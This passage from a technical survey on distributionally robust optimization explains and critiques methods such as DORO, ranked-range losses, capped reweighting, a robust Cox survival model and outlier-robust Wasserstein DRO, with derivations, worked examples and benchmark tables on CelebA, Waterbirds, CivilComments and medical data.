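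Far fewer labels are enough just to recognize the groups. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, train a small classifier on a few group-labeled images to predict the background, or the sex in CelebA. The classifier gives every training image a probability for each background. Group DRO then counts an image toward several groups in proportion to these probabilities, which suits images whose background shows both land and water.

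With 988 labeled CelebA images, this reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.4%. Ordinary group DRO reached 88.7% with group labels on all 182,637 training and validation images. On Waterbirds, it reached 89.2% with labels on 5% of the validation set, or about 60 images, compared with 90.7% for fully labeled group DRO and 76.0% for JTT with the same 60 images.

Ghosal and Li did not add outliers, and their method would not detect them. It predicts the background from the image but takes the class from the recorded label. If an attacker labels a landbird on land "waterbird", the background classifier correctly recognizes land, and nearly all of the image's weight goes to the rarest group, waterbirds on land.

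To find poison, a developer also has to check the labels against the trusted examples, as POTER does with its reference images. Planting more copies of a mislabeled image doesn't affect this check if the trusted set is untouched. Clean-label poison made from waterbirds on land would still pass, and a method that protects the rare group would give these images extra weight.

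## DORO: discard the highest losses, then train on the next highest

A developer with no verified examples or group labels can still try to use the size of the loss to tell outliers from a minority group. If outliers have the highest losses and the minority group the next highest, training should discard the outliers and concentrate on the minority group. Zhai and colleagues turned this idea into an objective in 2021 and called it DORO, for distributional and outlier robust optimization. They presented it as a positive answer to the open question from Hashimoto and colleagues.

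### The lowest of many worst cases

The DORO risk of a model is the lowest DRO risk it can have after the removal of a share $\varepsilon$ of the training data:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\varepsilon}(\theta)=\inf_{P'}\Big\{\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{B}_\rho(P')}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]\ :\ P_{\text{train}}=(1-\varepsilon)P'+\varepsilon\tilde P'\ \text{for some}\ \tilde P'\Big\}.$$

Here $P'$ is a candidate for the clean distribution, $\tilde P'$ is the distribution of the data the developer removes, and $\mathcal{B}_\rho(P')$ is the ambiguity set around $P'$. The infimum accounts for contamination, which happens before the developer chooses a model, and the supremum accounts for the shift, which happens afterward. The developer assumes the most favorable clean distribution consistent with the data, then the worst shift within its ambiguity set.

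DORO reduces to ordinary DRO when $\varepsilon=0$ and to trimming when it uses CVaR with $\alpha=1$. It therefore meets both checks that Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas propose for methods claimed to handle shift and outliers together.

The candidate $P'$ with the lowest DRO risk consists of the examples with the lowest losses. The dual form of the risk depends on the data only through how far each loss exceeds a threshold $\eta$, and removing the highest losses leaves the smallest average excess for every $\eta$.

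If $\varepsilon$ is at least the true contamination level, the clean distribution $P$ is among the candidates, because the removed portion can include clean data. The DORO risk on the contaminated data therefore cannot exceed the DRO risk on the clean data, but it can be far lower if the removed examples include the hardest clean ones.

### One batch at a time

Zhai and colleagues apply the definition to each training batch separately:

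1. Draw a batch of $n$ examples and compute their losses under the current model.
2. Sort the losses and drop the $\lfloor\varepsilon n\rfloor$ highest.
3. On the remaining examples, find the threshold $\eta$ that minimizes the dual form of CVaR or $\chi^2$-DRO.
4. Hold $\eta$ fixed and take one gradient step on the resulting objective.

For CVaR, the third step means finding the loss that separates the top fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining examples from the rest. The procedure borrows from iterative trimming, but it never retrains a model from scratch, and an example it drops from one batch can count in full the next time it comes up. It also works on streaming data.

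DORO sorts losses within each batch, so its removal of outliers is somewhat random. In the best CVaR-DORO runs on CelebA, the batch size was 400 and $\varepsilon$ was 0.005, so the algorithm dropped two images per batch. If 0.5% of the images are outliers, about one batch in seven contains none, and the algorithm drops two correct images. About one in three contains more than two, so at least one outlier stays in. A batch of 400 also contains three or four blond men on average, who are among the most likely to have the highest losses.

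### The ten losses again

In the ten-loss batch, DORO with $\varepsilon=0.1$ drops the mislabeled example, which has loss 4.0. The minority group makes up 2/9 of the remaining examples. CVaR at $\alpha=2/9$ averages the two highest remaining losses, 1.8 and 1.5, which gives 1.65. The dual form gives the same value. With $\eta=1.5$, only one loss exceeds $\eta$, by 0.3, and $1.5+4.5\times0.3/9=1.65$. This is the minority group's average loss, so the bound that was loose for plain CVaR is tight here.

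| Objective | Seven easy examples | Minority, loss 1.5 | Minority, loss 1.8 | Mislabeled, loss 4.0 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.2$ | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 2.90 |
| CVaR-DORO, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\alpha=2/9$ | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1.65 |
| $\chi^2$-DORO, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\alpha=2/9$ | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1.80 |
| CVaR-DORO, $\varepsilon=0.2$, $\alpha=1/4$ | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

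In the last row, DORO discards one example too many. It removes a genuine minority example along with the mislabeled one and puts half of its weight on an easy example.

If we swap two of the losses, so that the mislabeled example has a loss of 1.8 and a minority example has 4.0, DORO with $\varepsilon=0.1$ drops the minority example. It divides its weight between the mislabeled example and the other minority example, and its value is again 1.65, so we can't tell from the training loss that it dropped the wrong example. The minority group's average loss is now 2.75, so the DORO risk is no longer an upper bound on it. Plain CVaR would also have given the mislabeled example 50% of the weight, but it would have put the other half on the hardest minority example.

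Such swaps are plausible in practice, for instance with CelebA poison made from non-blond women.

### How large the guaranteed error is

The theorems assume that clean losses are rarely enormous. Let $\sigma_{2k}=(\mathbb{E}_P[\ell^{2k}])^{1/2k}$, which for $k=1$ is the root-mean-square loss on clean data. Let $\hat\theta$ be the model with the lowest DORO risk on the contaminated distribution, and suppose $\varepsilon$ covers the true contamination. Zhai and colleagues proved that

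$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat\theta;P)-\inf_\theta\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta;P)\ \le\ \frac{2k}{2k-1}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{2k}}{\alpha}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\Big)^{1-\frac{1}{2k}} .$$

For small $\varepsilon$ the error is of order $\varepsilon^{1-1/2k}$, which is $\sqrt\varepsilon$ when only the second moment is bounded and approaches $\varepsilon$ when all moments are. The proof has three steps:

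1. The kept data $P'$ and the clean data $P$ each make up a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the same training distribution, so they differ in at most a share $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ of their mass. With bounded moments, the CVaR of $\hat\theta$ on $P$ exceeds its CVaR on $P'$ by at most the error term.
2. No other model has a lower DORO risk than $\hat\theta$.
3. For every model, the DORO risk is at most the CVaR on clean data, because $P$ is one of the candidates.

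The exponent comes from the limit on how many clean examples can have large losses. At most a share $\varepsilon$ of them can have losses above $\sigma_{2k}\,\varepsilon^{-1/2k}$. Outliers with losses below that level can be indistinguishable from the clean tail, and if they make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, they shift the average loss by up to $\sigma_{2k}\,\varepsilon^{1-1/2k}$. CVaR averages over only a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, which multiplies the shift by $1/\alpha$.

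For $\chi^2$-DORO the error shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{1/2-1/2k}$, and the theorem requires $k>1$. At $k=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.005$, the $\varepsilon$ factor is about 0.27, compared with 0.02 for CVaR.

No algorithm can improve on these rates without further assumptions. The proof again uses two worlds with the same training data. In an example with $\varepsilon=1\%$, $\alpha=10\%$ and a root-mean-square loss of at most 1, model A has zero loss on 99% of the training data and a loss of 10 on the remaining 1%. Model B has a loss of 0.5 on everything.

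| World | CVaR of model A | CVaR of model B |
|---|---|---|
| The 1% are genuine | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| The 1% are outliers | 0 | 0.5 |

Whichever model the developer picks will be worse than the other by 0.5 in one of the worlds. For $k=1$ and small $\varepsilon$, this construction comes within a factor of four of the upper bound when $\alpha$ is at least $\tfrac12\sqrt\varepsilon$.

A third theorem concerns the worst group directly. If $\alpha$ is the share of the smallest group and $\sigma$ bounds the root-mean-square loss of every model on clean data, then

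$$\max_g\mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell]\ \le\ \max\Big\{3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}(\theta;P_{\text{train}}),\ \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}\Big\},$$

where $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}$ is the DORO risk. The smallest CelebA group has $\alpha\approx0.008$, and the best-performing $\varepsilon$ was 0.005. The second term is then about $27\sigma$. If the root-mean-square loss were only 0.3, the theorem would allow the worst group an average loss of 8, whereas guessing at random between two classes gives 0.69.

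The moment assumption alone gives a tighter bound. A group with share $\alpha$ contributes $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell^2]$ to the mean squared loss, so its average loss is at most $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$, which is $11\sigma$ for blond men, who make up 0.85% of the data. The theorem improves on this only for groups more than about nine times as large as the contamination, which at $\varepsilon=0.5\%$ means groups above 4.5% of the data.

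All three theorems also assume unlimited data, and the first applies only to the model that exactly minimizes DORO risk. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that this model is generally hard to find when training neural networks, so the case for DORO in deep learning depends on experiments.

### Results on three datasets

Zhai and colleagues compared five objectives, using a small network on COMPAS, a ResNet-18 on CelebA and a BERT model on CivilComments. For CelebA they crossed eight attributes, such as sex, age and hair type, with the two classes to get 16 overlapping groups, whereas most other studies use four. The table gives worst-group accuracies with 95% confidence intervals over ten runs (five for CivilComments).

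| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% ± 0.2 | 53.9% ± 2.0 | 64.6% ± 2.5 |
| CVaR | 68.2% ± 0.3 | 66.4% ± 2.3 | 63.9% ± 4.4 |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.1% ± 0.1 | 72.2% ± 3.1 | 68.0% ± 2.1 |
| $\chi^2$-DRO | 67.3% ± 0.6 | 67.8% ± 3.2 | 65.6% ± 1.5 |
| $\chi^2$-DORO | 69.2% ± 0.1 | 68.3% ± 1.8 | 67.2% ± 2.5 |

The strongest result is CVaR-DORO on CelebA. Its worst-group accuracy was almost 6 points higher than CVaR's, and its average accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 82.8% for CVaR and 95.0% for ERM. It therefore recovered most of the average accuracy that CVaR lost. For $\chi^2$-DRO on the same data, removing the highest losses raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.6 points, well inside the intervals, and average accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.2%. On CivilComments, the intervals of DRO and DORO overlap for both divergences. On COMPAS, DORO undid the damage that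 DRO had caused, but the best version beat ERM by only 0.4 points.

DORO also made training steadier, though worst-group accuracy still varied more than with ERM. On CelebA, Zhai and colleagues measured the standard deviation of test accuracy across passes through the data. For average accuracy, it fell from 11.5 points with CVaR to 4.0 with CVaR-DORO. For worst-group accuracy, it fell from 21.5 to 16.8 points, compared with 8.6 for ERM. With swings that large, the final score depends heavily on which pass the developer keeps the model from.

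These experiments tested DORO on errors and unusual examples already in the datasets, with no attacker. The results therefore provide little evidence about how DORO handles deliberately poisoned examples, which need not have the highest losses.

### Choosing α and ε

In theory, the developer should set $\alpha$ to the share of the smallest group and $\varepsilon$ to at least the share of outliers. In the CelebA experiments with $\varepsilon=0.01$, however, worst-group accuracy for both versions of DORO was highest at $\alpha=0.25$, about thirty times the smallest group's actual share, and lower at 0.3.

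At $\alpha=0.25$, CVaR-DORO can multiply any example's weight by at most about four, so blond men can make up no more than about 3.4% of its training weight. $\chi^2$-DORO can give single examples far more weight, but at this setting neither version's guarantee covers a group as small as blond men. A large $\alpha$ probably helps by reducing the influence of ordinary noise and of outliers that DORO fails to remove, since CVaR-DORO, for example, averages over 100 images per batch instead of three.

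On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose and then fell as $\varepsilon$, the share of examples removed, grew. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, it peaked at $\varepsilon = 0.005$. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that CelebA's real noise level is close to this, or about 800 wrong or useless images. They did not check any images, and the best removal rate could also reflect a balance between removing outliers and losing minority examples. On COMPAS the best $\varepsilon$ was 0.2, about the share of records they had removed in their cleaning experiment.

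DORO trains without group labels, but all of these choices relied on them. The researchers searched over $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ for the best worst-group accuracy and kept the pass with the best worst-group accuracy on a labeled validation set. An appendix reports CelebA results for three rules that select the pass without group labels: highest average accuracy, lowest CVaR and lowest CVaR-DORO risk on the validation set.

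| Training method | Selected with group labels | By average accuracy | By CVaR | By DORO risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9% | 45.8% | 44.8% | 44.5% |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.2$ | 49.9% | 39.3% | 38.7% | 38.8% |
| CVaR-DORO, $\alpha=0.2$ | 72.2% | 45.4% | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| $\chi^2$-DRO, $\alpha=0.2$ | 63.4% | 20.7% | 21.4% | 25.5% |
| $\chi^2$-DORO, $\alpha=0.2$ | 65.4% | 22.1% | 29.8% | 23.6% |

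When models are selected without group labels, ERM has the best worst-group accuracy in every column. CVaR-DORO loses 27 points when selected by average accuracy, which is more than its entire advantage over ERM. Zhai and colleagues explain that CVaR is only an upper bound on the worst group's loss, so the model with the lowest CVaR need not have the lowest worst-group loss. They add that a result of Hu, Niu and colleagues on the 0-1 loss implies that no selection rule without group information is provably better than choosing the model with the highest average accuracy. They leave selection without group labels as an open problem.

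Better search methods solve only part of this problem. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) replaces the grid of candidate settings with continuous optimization, in which an outer problem adjusts the robustness settings while an inner one trains the model. This removes the error from trying only a few values. A developer still needs a criterion for the outer problem, and on CelebA the available criteria that don't use group labels resulted in choosing the wrong models.

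### Ranked ranges

The same objective had appeared a year earlier in another form. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning by Minimizing the Sum of Ranked Range*, sort the losses and add up those between two ranks. *Sum of Ranked Range Loss for Supervised Learning* (2021), a longer treatment, defines the sum as a difference. Write $\phi_k$ for the sum of the $k$ highest losses. For $m<k$, the average of the ranked range is

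$$\frac{\phi_k-\phi_m}{k-m}.$$

For the ten losses with $m=1$ and $k=3$, this is $(7.3-4.0)/2=1.65$, the same as CVaR-DORO with $\varepsilon=m/n$ and $\alpha=(k-m)/(n-m)$.

If every loss is convex in the parameters, so are $\phi_k$ and $\phi_m$. The objective is their difference, which usually isn't convex, but the difference-of-convex algorithm can handle it. Each round replaces $\phi_m$ with its linear approximation at the current model, then solves the resulting convex problem to get the next model. With suitable losses, the objective never rises from one round to the next, although the procedure can stop at a point that is not the global minimum.

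In effect, the method subtracts the gradients that the $m$ worst-fitted examples had at the start of the round. DORO instead selects the examples to ignore at every gradient step, using only the current batch.

### Capping the weight

Discarding correct examples can make training worse. Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that DORO assumes too strong an adversary and so wastes data. Zhai and colleagues maintain that DORO throws nothing away, since it can use a dropped example later. That is true of examples whose loss does not stay among the highest, but DORO keeps dropping the others and so wastes any that are correct.

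The alternative of Kumar and colleagues keeps every example and limits how much weight it can have. Their method, RGD (re-weighted gradient descent), multiplies each example's gradient by

$$w=e^{\gamma\min(\ell,\tau)},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{\tau+1}.$$

Without the cap $\tau$, these are the weights of tilted risk minimization with a positive tilt. With it, all losses above $\tau$ have the same weight, which is always less than $e\approx2.7$ times the weight of an example with zero loss. In the ten-loss batch with $\tau=1$, the weights come out as follows:

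| Weights | Seven easy examples | Two minority examples | Mislabeled example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| $e^{\ell/2}$, no cap | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| $e^{\min(\ell,1)/2}$ | 61% | 26% | 13% |

The cap gives each minority example a modest boost and the mislabeled example no more than that. Swapping the losses 4.0 and 1.8 has no effect, because both exceed the cap. The method is therefore much safer than DORO when the outlier isn't the worst-fitted example, but much weaker when it is, because the mislabeled example still gets more weight than under ERM.

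On ImageNet with a vision transformer, RGD reached 79.1% accuracy, against 78.4% for ERM and 78.0% for tilted risk minimization. The best result without the cap was about one point lower. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped at random, RGD reached 88.9%, ERM 70.8% and tilted risk minimization 73.2%, though the standard deviation for tilted risk minimization was 32 points. The cap accounts for the difference from the uncapped method, but it doesn't explain the 18-point gain over ERM, because a mislabeled example above the cap has at least as large a share of the weight as under ERM.

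There is less evidence about minorities. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 73.7%. Kumar and colleagues report no worst-group accuracies for the flipped labels. They say they are concerned with accidental outliers, not malicious ones.

### Averaging instead of taking the worst case

DORO's filter also works with objectives that have no single worst case. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, start from economists' models of people who dislike unknown odds. Their developer does not prepare for the worst distribution in a set. Training instead uses many random distributions, each a random reweighting of the data mixed with some draws from a prior distribution. For each distribution $m$ it computes the average loss $R_m(\theta)$, and then it minimizes

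$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\varphi\big(R_m(\theta)\big),\qquad \varphi(t)=\beta e^{t/\beta}-\beta .$$

Since $\varphi$ curves upward, distributions with a high loss count more. In a gradient step, two distributions with average losses of 1 and 3 have weights in the ratio 1 to 7.4 when $\beta=1$ and 1 to 1.2 when $\beta=10$. A large $\beta$ therefore weights the distributions almost equally, and a small one puts nearly all the weight on the distribution with the highest loss.

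The weights still favor the reweightings with the most outliers. Bariletto and colleagues tested this on linear regression with 100 observations and 90 features, of which only five mattered, after replacing 5% of the observations with draws from a very different distribution. Training loss fell and settled, but error on new data grew, became unstable, and eventually exceeded that of ordinary least squares. They then added DORO's step, which drops the worst-fitted share $\varepsilon$ of observations at every update. Error on new data stabilized below that of ordinary least squares, and the improvement held on average over 200 simulated datasets.

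They also prove that the filtered method converges to the best model for clean data if the trimmed average loss converges to the true expected loss for every model under consideration. This condition is hard to meet because a model that fits the outliers well has its highest losses on clean examples. Trimming removes those examples, so the model's trimmed loss stays below its true loss however much data there is. The theorem also covers only the average loss on clean data, not the loss on each group.

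### Survival times under shift and contamination

DORO needs a separate loss for each example, and some models do not have one. Survival analysis predicts how long it takes until an event such as death. For many patients, the study ends before the event happens, and all the researcher knows is that they survived at least that long. The Cox model, the standard tool, gives each patient a risk score $f_\theta(x)$. Its loss compares the score of each patient who died with the scores of everyone still under observation at that moment. With weights $q_i$ on the patients, it is

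$$\mathcal{L}(q,\theta)=-\sum_{i}q_i\delta_i\Big[f_\theta(x_i)-\log\sum_{j:\,y_j\ge y_i}q_j e^{f_\theta(x_j)}\Big],$$

where $y_i$ is the observed time and $\delta_i$ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 otherwise. Each patient's weight appears in the terms of many others, so there is no list of losses to sort.

In October 2026, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models Under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, extended the idea to this case by working with the weights directly. They use two sets of them:

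$$\min_\theta\ \min_{q'}\ \max_{q}\ \mathcal{L}(q,\theta),\qquad q'_i\le\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)n},\qquad q_i\le\frac{q'_i}{\alpha}.$$

The weights in each set, $q'$ and $q$, are non-negative and add up to 1. $q'$ can reduce a suspected outlier's weight to zero. $q$ concentrates on the hardest patients, but no patient's weight in $q$ can exceed $1/\alpha$ times their weight in $q'$. For losses that are simple sums, Kim and colleagues prove that the solution is CVaR-DORO, which drops the share $\varepsilon$ of patients with the highest losses and averages the next highest $\alpha(1-\varepsilon)n$ losses.

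Training alternates between three updates. It first raises $q$ for patients whose extra weight would increase the loss. It then lowers $q'$ for patients who have reached their cap and would increase the loss most if the cap were higher. After several rounds of these two updates, it takes a gradient step on the model. A convergence proof covers only starting points close to a local solution and assumes that the algorithm maximizes over $q$ exactly.

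The first simulation has 3,000 training patients, of whom 90% belong to a majority, 8% to a minority and 2% are outliers. Two features determine the risk. Both raise it in the majority, one raises it and the other lowers it in the minority, and both lower it steeply among the outliers. The test set is clean, and 20% of its patients belong to the minority. Kim and colleagues score models by the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order. Random ordering scores 0.5. The ordinary Cox model had a worst-group C-index of about 0.55. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the new method reached about 0.70, but with $\varepsilon=0$ its score fluctuated widely, as that of $\chi^2$-DRO did.

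Results were less favorable in a harder simulation with ten features and fewer patients, half of whom were incompletely observed. The shares of minority patients and outliers were the same as before. All the robust methods used a robustness setting of 0.1.

| Method | Overall, 500 patients | Worst group, 500 patients | Overall, 1,000 patients | Worst group, 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox model | 0.787 | 0.456 | 0.782 | 0.449 |
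| $\chi^2$-DRO | 0.628 | 0.469 | 0.557 | 0.422 |
| New method, $\varepsilon=0$ | 0.599 | 0.469 | 0.592 | 0.441 |
| New method, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | 0.732 | 0.475 | 0.716 | 0.522 |
| New method, $\varepsilon=0.02$ | 0.737 | 0.522 | 0.746 | 0.455 |
| New method, $\varepsilon=0.05$ | 0.764 | 0.458 | 0.774 | 0.460 |

Removing outliers clearly restores overall accuracy, but the benefit to the worst group is small and depends on $\varepsilon$. Even the best value for that group, 0.522, is barely better than random order, and the standard deviations over ten runs are around 0.06. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ the gain over the Cox model almost disappears, possibly because this setting removes 3% of the data beyond the 2% that are outliers, and that 3% could include more than a third of the minority.

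Kim and colleagues also used two medical datasets with four groups each. METABRIC has 1,793 breast cancer patients, grouped by age and estrogen receptor status, and its smallest group has 134. FLC has 7,874 residents of a Minnesota county, grouped by age and sex. To create outliers, the researchers took the training patients whom a fitted Cox model rated at the highest risk and gave them new survival times, as if their risk were the reverse. They did this to 2% of patients for linear models and 5% for neural networks. The worst-group C-indices are:

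| Method | METABRIC, linear | METABRIC, neural | FLC, linear | FLC, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Cox model | 0.501 | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.623 |
| Outlier-robust Cox model | 0.562 | 0.545 | 0.611 | 0.602 |
| $\chi^2$-DRO | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.626 | 0.624 |
| New method | 0.613 | 0.585 | 0.631 | 0.630 |

On METABRIC the new method was better than every alternative for the worst group and overall, and it stayed ahead with larger networks. On FLC its lead over $\chi^2$-DRO was about 0.005, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.04. It also predicted survival probabilities less accurately there, with an integrated Brier score (a squared error, so lower is better) of 0.119 for the linear version and 0.100 for the standard Cox model.

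Unlike the 2021 DORO experiments, Kim and colleagues' experiments used no group labels to choose settings. They chose the settings with the lowest average loss over the 5% or 10% of validation examples with the highest loss, much like the CVaR rule that had failed on CelebA. However, they added outliers only to the training data, so the validation set was clean. A developer who holds out part of a contaminated dataset would have outliers among those high-loss examples, and the rule would then favor models that fit the outliers.

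## Wasserstein distances and robust gradient estimates

DORO filters examples by their loss, so it keeps any poison that the model fits well. Other methods use the location of the examples instead, starting from the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one dataset must move to turn it into another.

### The cost of moving data

A transport plan $\pi$ assigns each bit of probability in a distribution $P$ to a place in another distribution $Q$. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

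$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[\|z-z'\|^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

For $p=1$ it is the average distance that the data have to travel, and for $p=2$ the root-mean-square distance.

Suppose ten data points lie at $x=1$, $y=1$, and an attacker moves one of them to $x=100$, $y=-100$. Moving it back means carrying a tenth of the data over a distance of 141, so $W_1$ between the clean and the recorded data is 14.1. The total variation distance is 10% wherever the attacker puts the point, but the Wasserstein distance keeps growing as the point moves farther away. *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (2020) shows that an adversary can make the Wasserstein distance arbitrarily large by choosing the outliers.

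Wasserstein DRO takes the worst case over all distributions within a distance $\rho$ of the training data. These distributions can include examples that never occurred in training, so the method suits shifts that change the inputs slightly, such as when a hospital buys a new camera. Li and colleagues advise keeping $\rho$ fixed when it represents an expected shift. When DRO only guards against overfitting, $\rho$ can shrink as the dataset grows.

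### When the worst case is a norm penalty

For many linear models, this worst case has a simple formula. Suppose that inputs can move but labels cannot, and that the loss depends on the input only through the prediction $w\cdot x$. Suppose also that the loss is $\zeta$-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most $\zeta$ times the change in the prediction. Moving an input by a distance $\delta$ changes the prediction by at most $\|w\|\delta$, and so changes the loss by at most $\zeta\|w\|\delta$. The average distance is at most $\rho$, so the average loss can rise by at most $\rho\zeta\|w\|$.

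For absolute error, the Huber loss, the hinge loss and the logistic loss, moving a tiny share of the data very far in the worst direction attains this bound. Wasserstein-1 DRO is then ERM plus a penalty:

$$\sup_{Q:\ W_1(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\rho\,\zeta\,\|w\| .$$

The norm here is the Euclidean one if Euclidean distance measures the moves, and its dual norm otherwise.

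The penalty does not depend on the data, so every training example keeps its weight of $1/n$. In the ten-loss batch, the mislabeled example has 10% of the weight, compared with 33% under CVaR at $\alpha=0.3$, and the two minority examples together keep 20%. This objective therefore does less harm than CVaR when labels are wrong, but it does not specifically help a group that the model fits badly.

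The Lipschitz condition is essential. With squared error, which is not Lipschitz, an adversary can move a share $m$ of the data by a distance $\rho/m$ and stay within the $W_1$ budget. This adds roughly $\|w\|^2\rho^2/m$ to the loss, which grows without limit as $m$ shrinks. Squared error needs a $W_2$ budget, under which the worst-case loss is $(\mathrm{RMSE} + \rho\|w\|)^2$, where RMSE is the root-mean-square error.

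Keeping equal weights doesn't make the method robust. Fit the line $y=wx$ to the ten points above, using absolute error. The objective is

$$0.9\,|w-1|+10\,|w+1|+\rho\,|w| ,$$

because the planted point has an input of 100 and so its loss changes 100 times as fast with $w$ as that of a clean point. The minimum is at $w=-1$ for any $\rho$ below 9.1 and at $w=0$ for any larger one. The clean data say $w=1$, and no choice of $\rho$ gives even the right sign.

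### Leaving out the data that cost most to move

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, allow a share $\varepsilon$ of the data to change freely before they measure the distance:

$$W_p^{\varepsilon}(P,Q)=\inf_{P':\ \mathrm{TV}(P',P)\le\varepsilon}W_p(P',Q).$$

This in effect discards the share of the points that would have to move farthest. With $\varepsilon=10\%$, the distance between the recorded and the clean points falls from 14.1 to 0.

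Their objective uses this distance together with a family $\mathcal{G}$ of well-behaved distributions, in the sense of Zhu and colleagues:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{G},\ W_p^{\varepsilon}(\hat P_n,Q)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)].$$

The main example of $\mathcal{G}$ contains every distribution whose variance is at most 1 in each direction. The adversary may shift all the training points by a small average distance $\rho$ and then replace a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them. Nietert and colleagues evaluate the trained model on the clean distribution, so here $\rho$ covers both errors in the training data and sampling error.

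Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the best model's loss, as a function of the data point. With $W_1$, the trained model's loss on clean data exceeds that of the best model by at most a constant times

$$L\big(\rho+\sqrt{d\varepsilon}\big),$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the data. The square root comes from what the variance limit still permits. If the variance is at most 1 in each of $d$ directions, the mean squared distance from the center is at most $d$, so a share $\varepsilon$ of perfectly clean data could lie at a distance of $\sqrt{d/\varepsilon}$. The developer can't tell such points from outliers, and bringing them to the center costs $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/\varepsilon}=\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$. With 100 dimensions and $\varepsilon=1\%$, the points could be 100 units away, at a cost of 1.

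Nietert and colleagues construct regression problems in which every learning rule has an error of at least this order for some clean distribution in $\mathcal{G}$ and some permitted corruption of it, so no method can guarantee a better order in general. If the clean data have tails as light as those of a normal distribution, the second term falls to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d+\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, which is about 0.1 instead of 1 in the same example.

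The dimension also matters less when the best model's loss depends only on $k$ linear combinations of the coordinates. In that case, $\sqrt{k\varepsilon}$ replaces $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$, again with a matching lower bound. Linear regression with absolute error has $k=1$, since the loss depends only on $w\cdot x-y$. With 10,000 dimensions and $\varepsilon=1\%$, the term falls from 10 to 0.1.

Despite these gains, the amount of data still matters, because the radius must also cover the distance between the sample and the distribution it came from. With $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, this distance generally shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$, so halving it in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as many examples. Nietert and colleagues give conditions under which a much smaller radius, of order $1/\sqrt n$, is enough.

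### What the moment bound does

The variance limit makes the problem hard to compute, so Nietert and colleagues first estimate a center $z_0$ with a trimmed mean of each coordinate. They then require only that the mean squared distance from $z_0$ be at most $\sigma^2$. With a slightly different, one-sided version of the robust distance, the worst-case loss becomes

$$\inf_{\lambda_1,\lambda_2\ge0}\Big\{\lambda_1\sigma^2+\lambda_2\rho^p+\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}\Big[\sup_{\xi}\ \ell(\xi)-\lambda_1\|\xi-z_0\|^2-\lambda_2\|\xi-z\|^p\Big]\Big\}.$$

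The score of a training point $z$ is the supremum over $\xi$ of the loss at $\xi$ minus two penalties, one weighted by $\lambda_2$ for the distance of $\xi$ from $z$ and one weighted by $\lambda_1$ for its distance from the center. CVaR then leaves out the fraction $\varepsilon$ of training points with the lowest scores. A distant outlier can have a high loss and still a low score because of the penalty for distance from the center.

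In the line example with $z_0=(1,1)$, $\varepsilon=10\%$ and $\rho=0$, the planted point's squared distance from the center is about 20,000, so its weight in the worst case can't exceed $\sigma^2/20{,}000$.

| Limit $\sigma$ | Largest weight on the planted point | Fitted $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | −0.98 |
| 20 | 2.0% | −0.98 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1 |

The fit changes sign at a weight of about 1%, which corresponds to $\sigma\approx14$. If the tenth point were a genuine rare case, the clean data would have $\sigma\approx45$, and a limit of 10 on $\sigma$ would wrongly exclude those data. The model would then predict 100 for that case instead of the correct −100.

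A developer therefore needs some outside knowledge. Nietert and colleagues show that matching their bounds efficiently requires knowing the size of the small perturbations and either $\varepsilon$ or $\sigma$, up to constant factors. Knowing only upper limits on all three quantities still gives a guarantee, though a looser one.

Their main experiments are small linear regressions on synthetic data. In one, they drew 10 to 100 points in ten dimensions and added 0.1 to every output. For a random tenth of the points, they also multiplied the inputs by 8 and the outputs by −64. The new method had a low excess loss when it assumed 10% or 20% contamination, but not when it assumed none. They chose this corruption because ordinary Wasserstein DRO does arbitrarily badly on it as the multiplier grows, so the comparison was bound to favor their method if the theory was right. The experiment doesn't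 show how often real outliers look like this.

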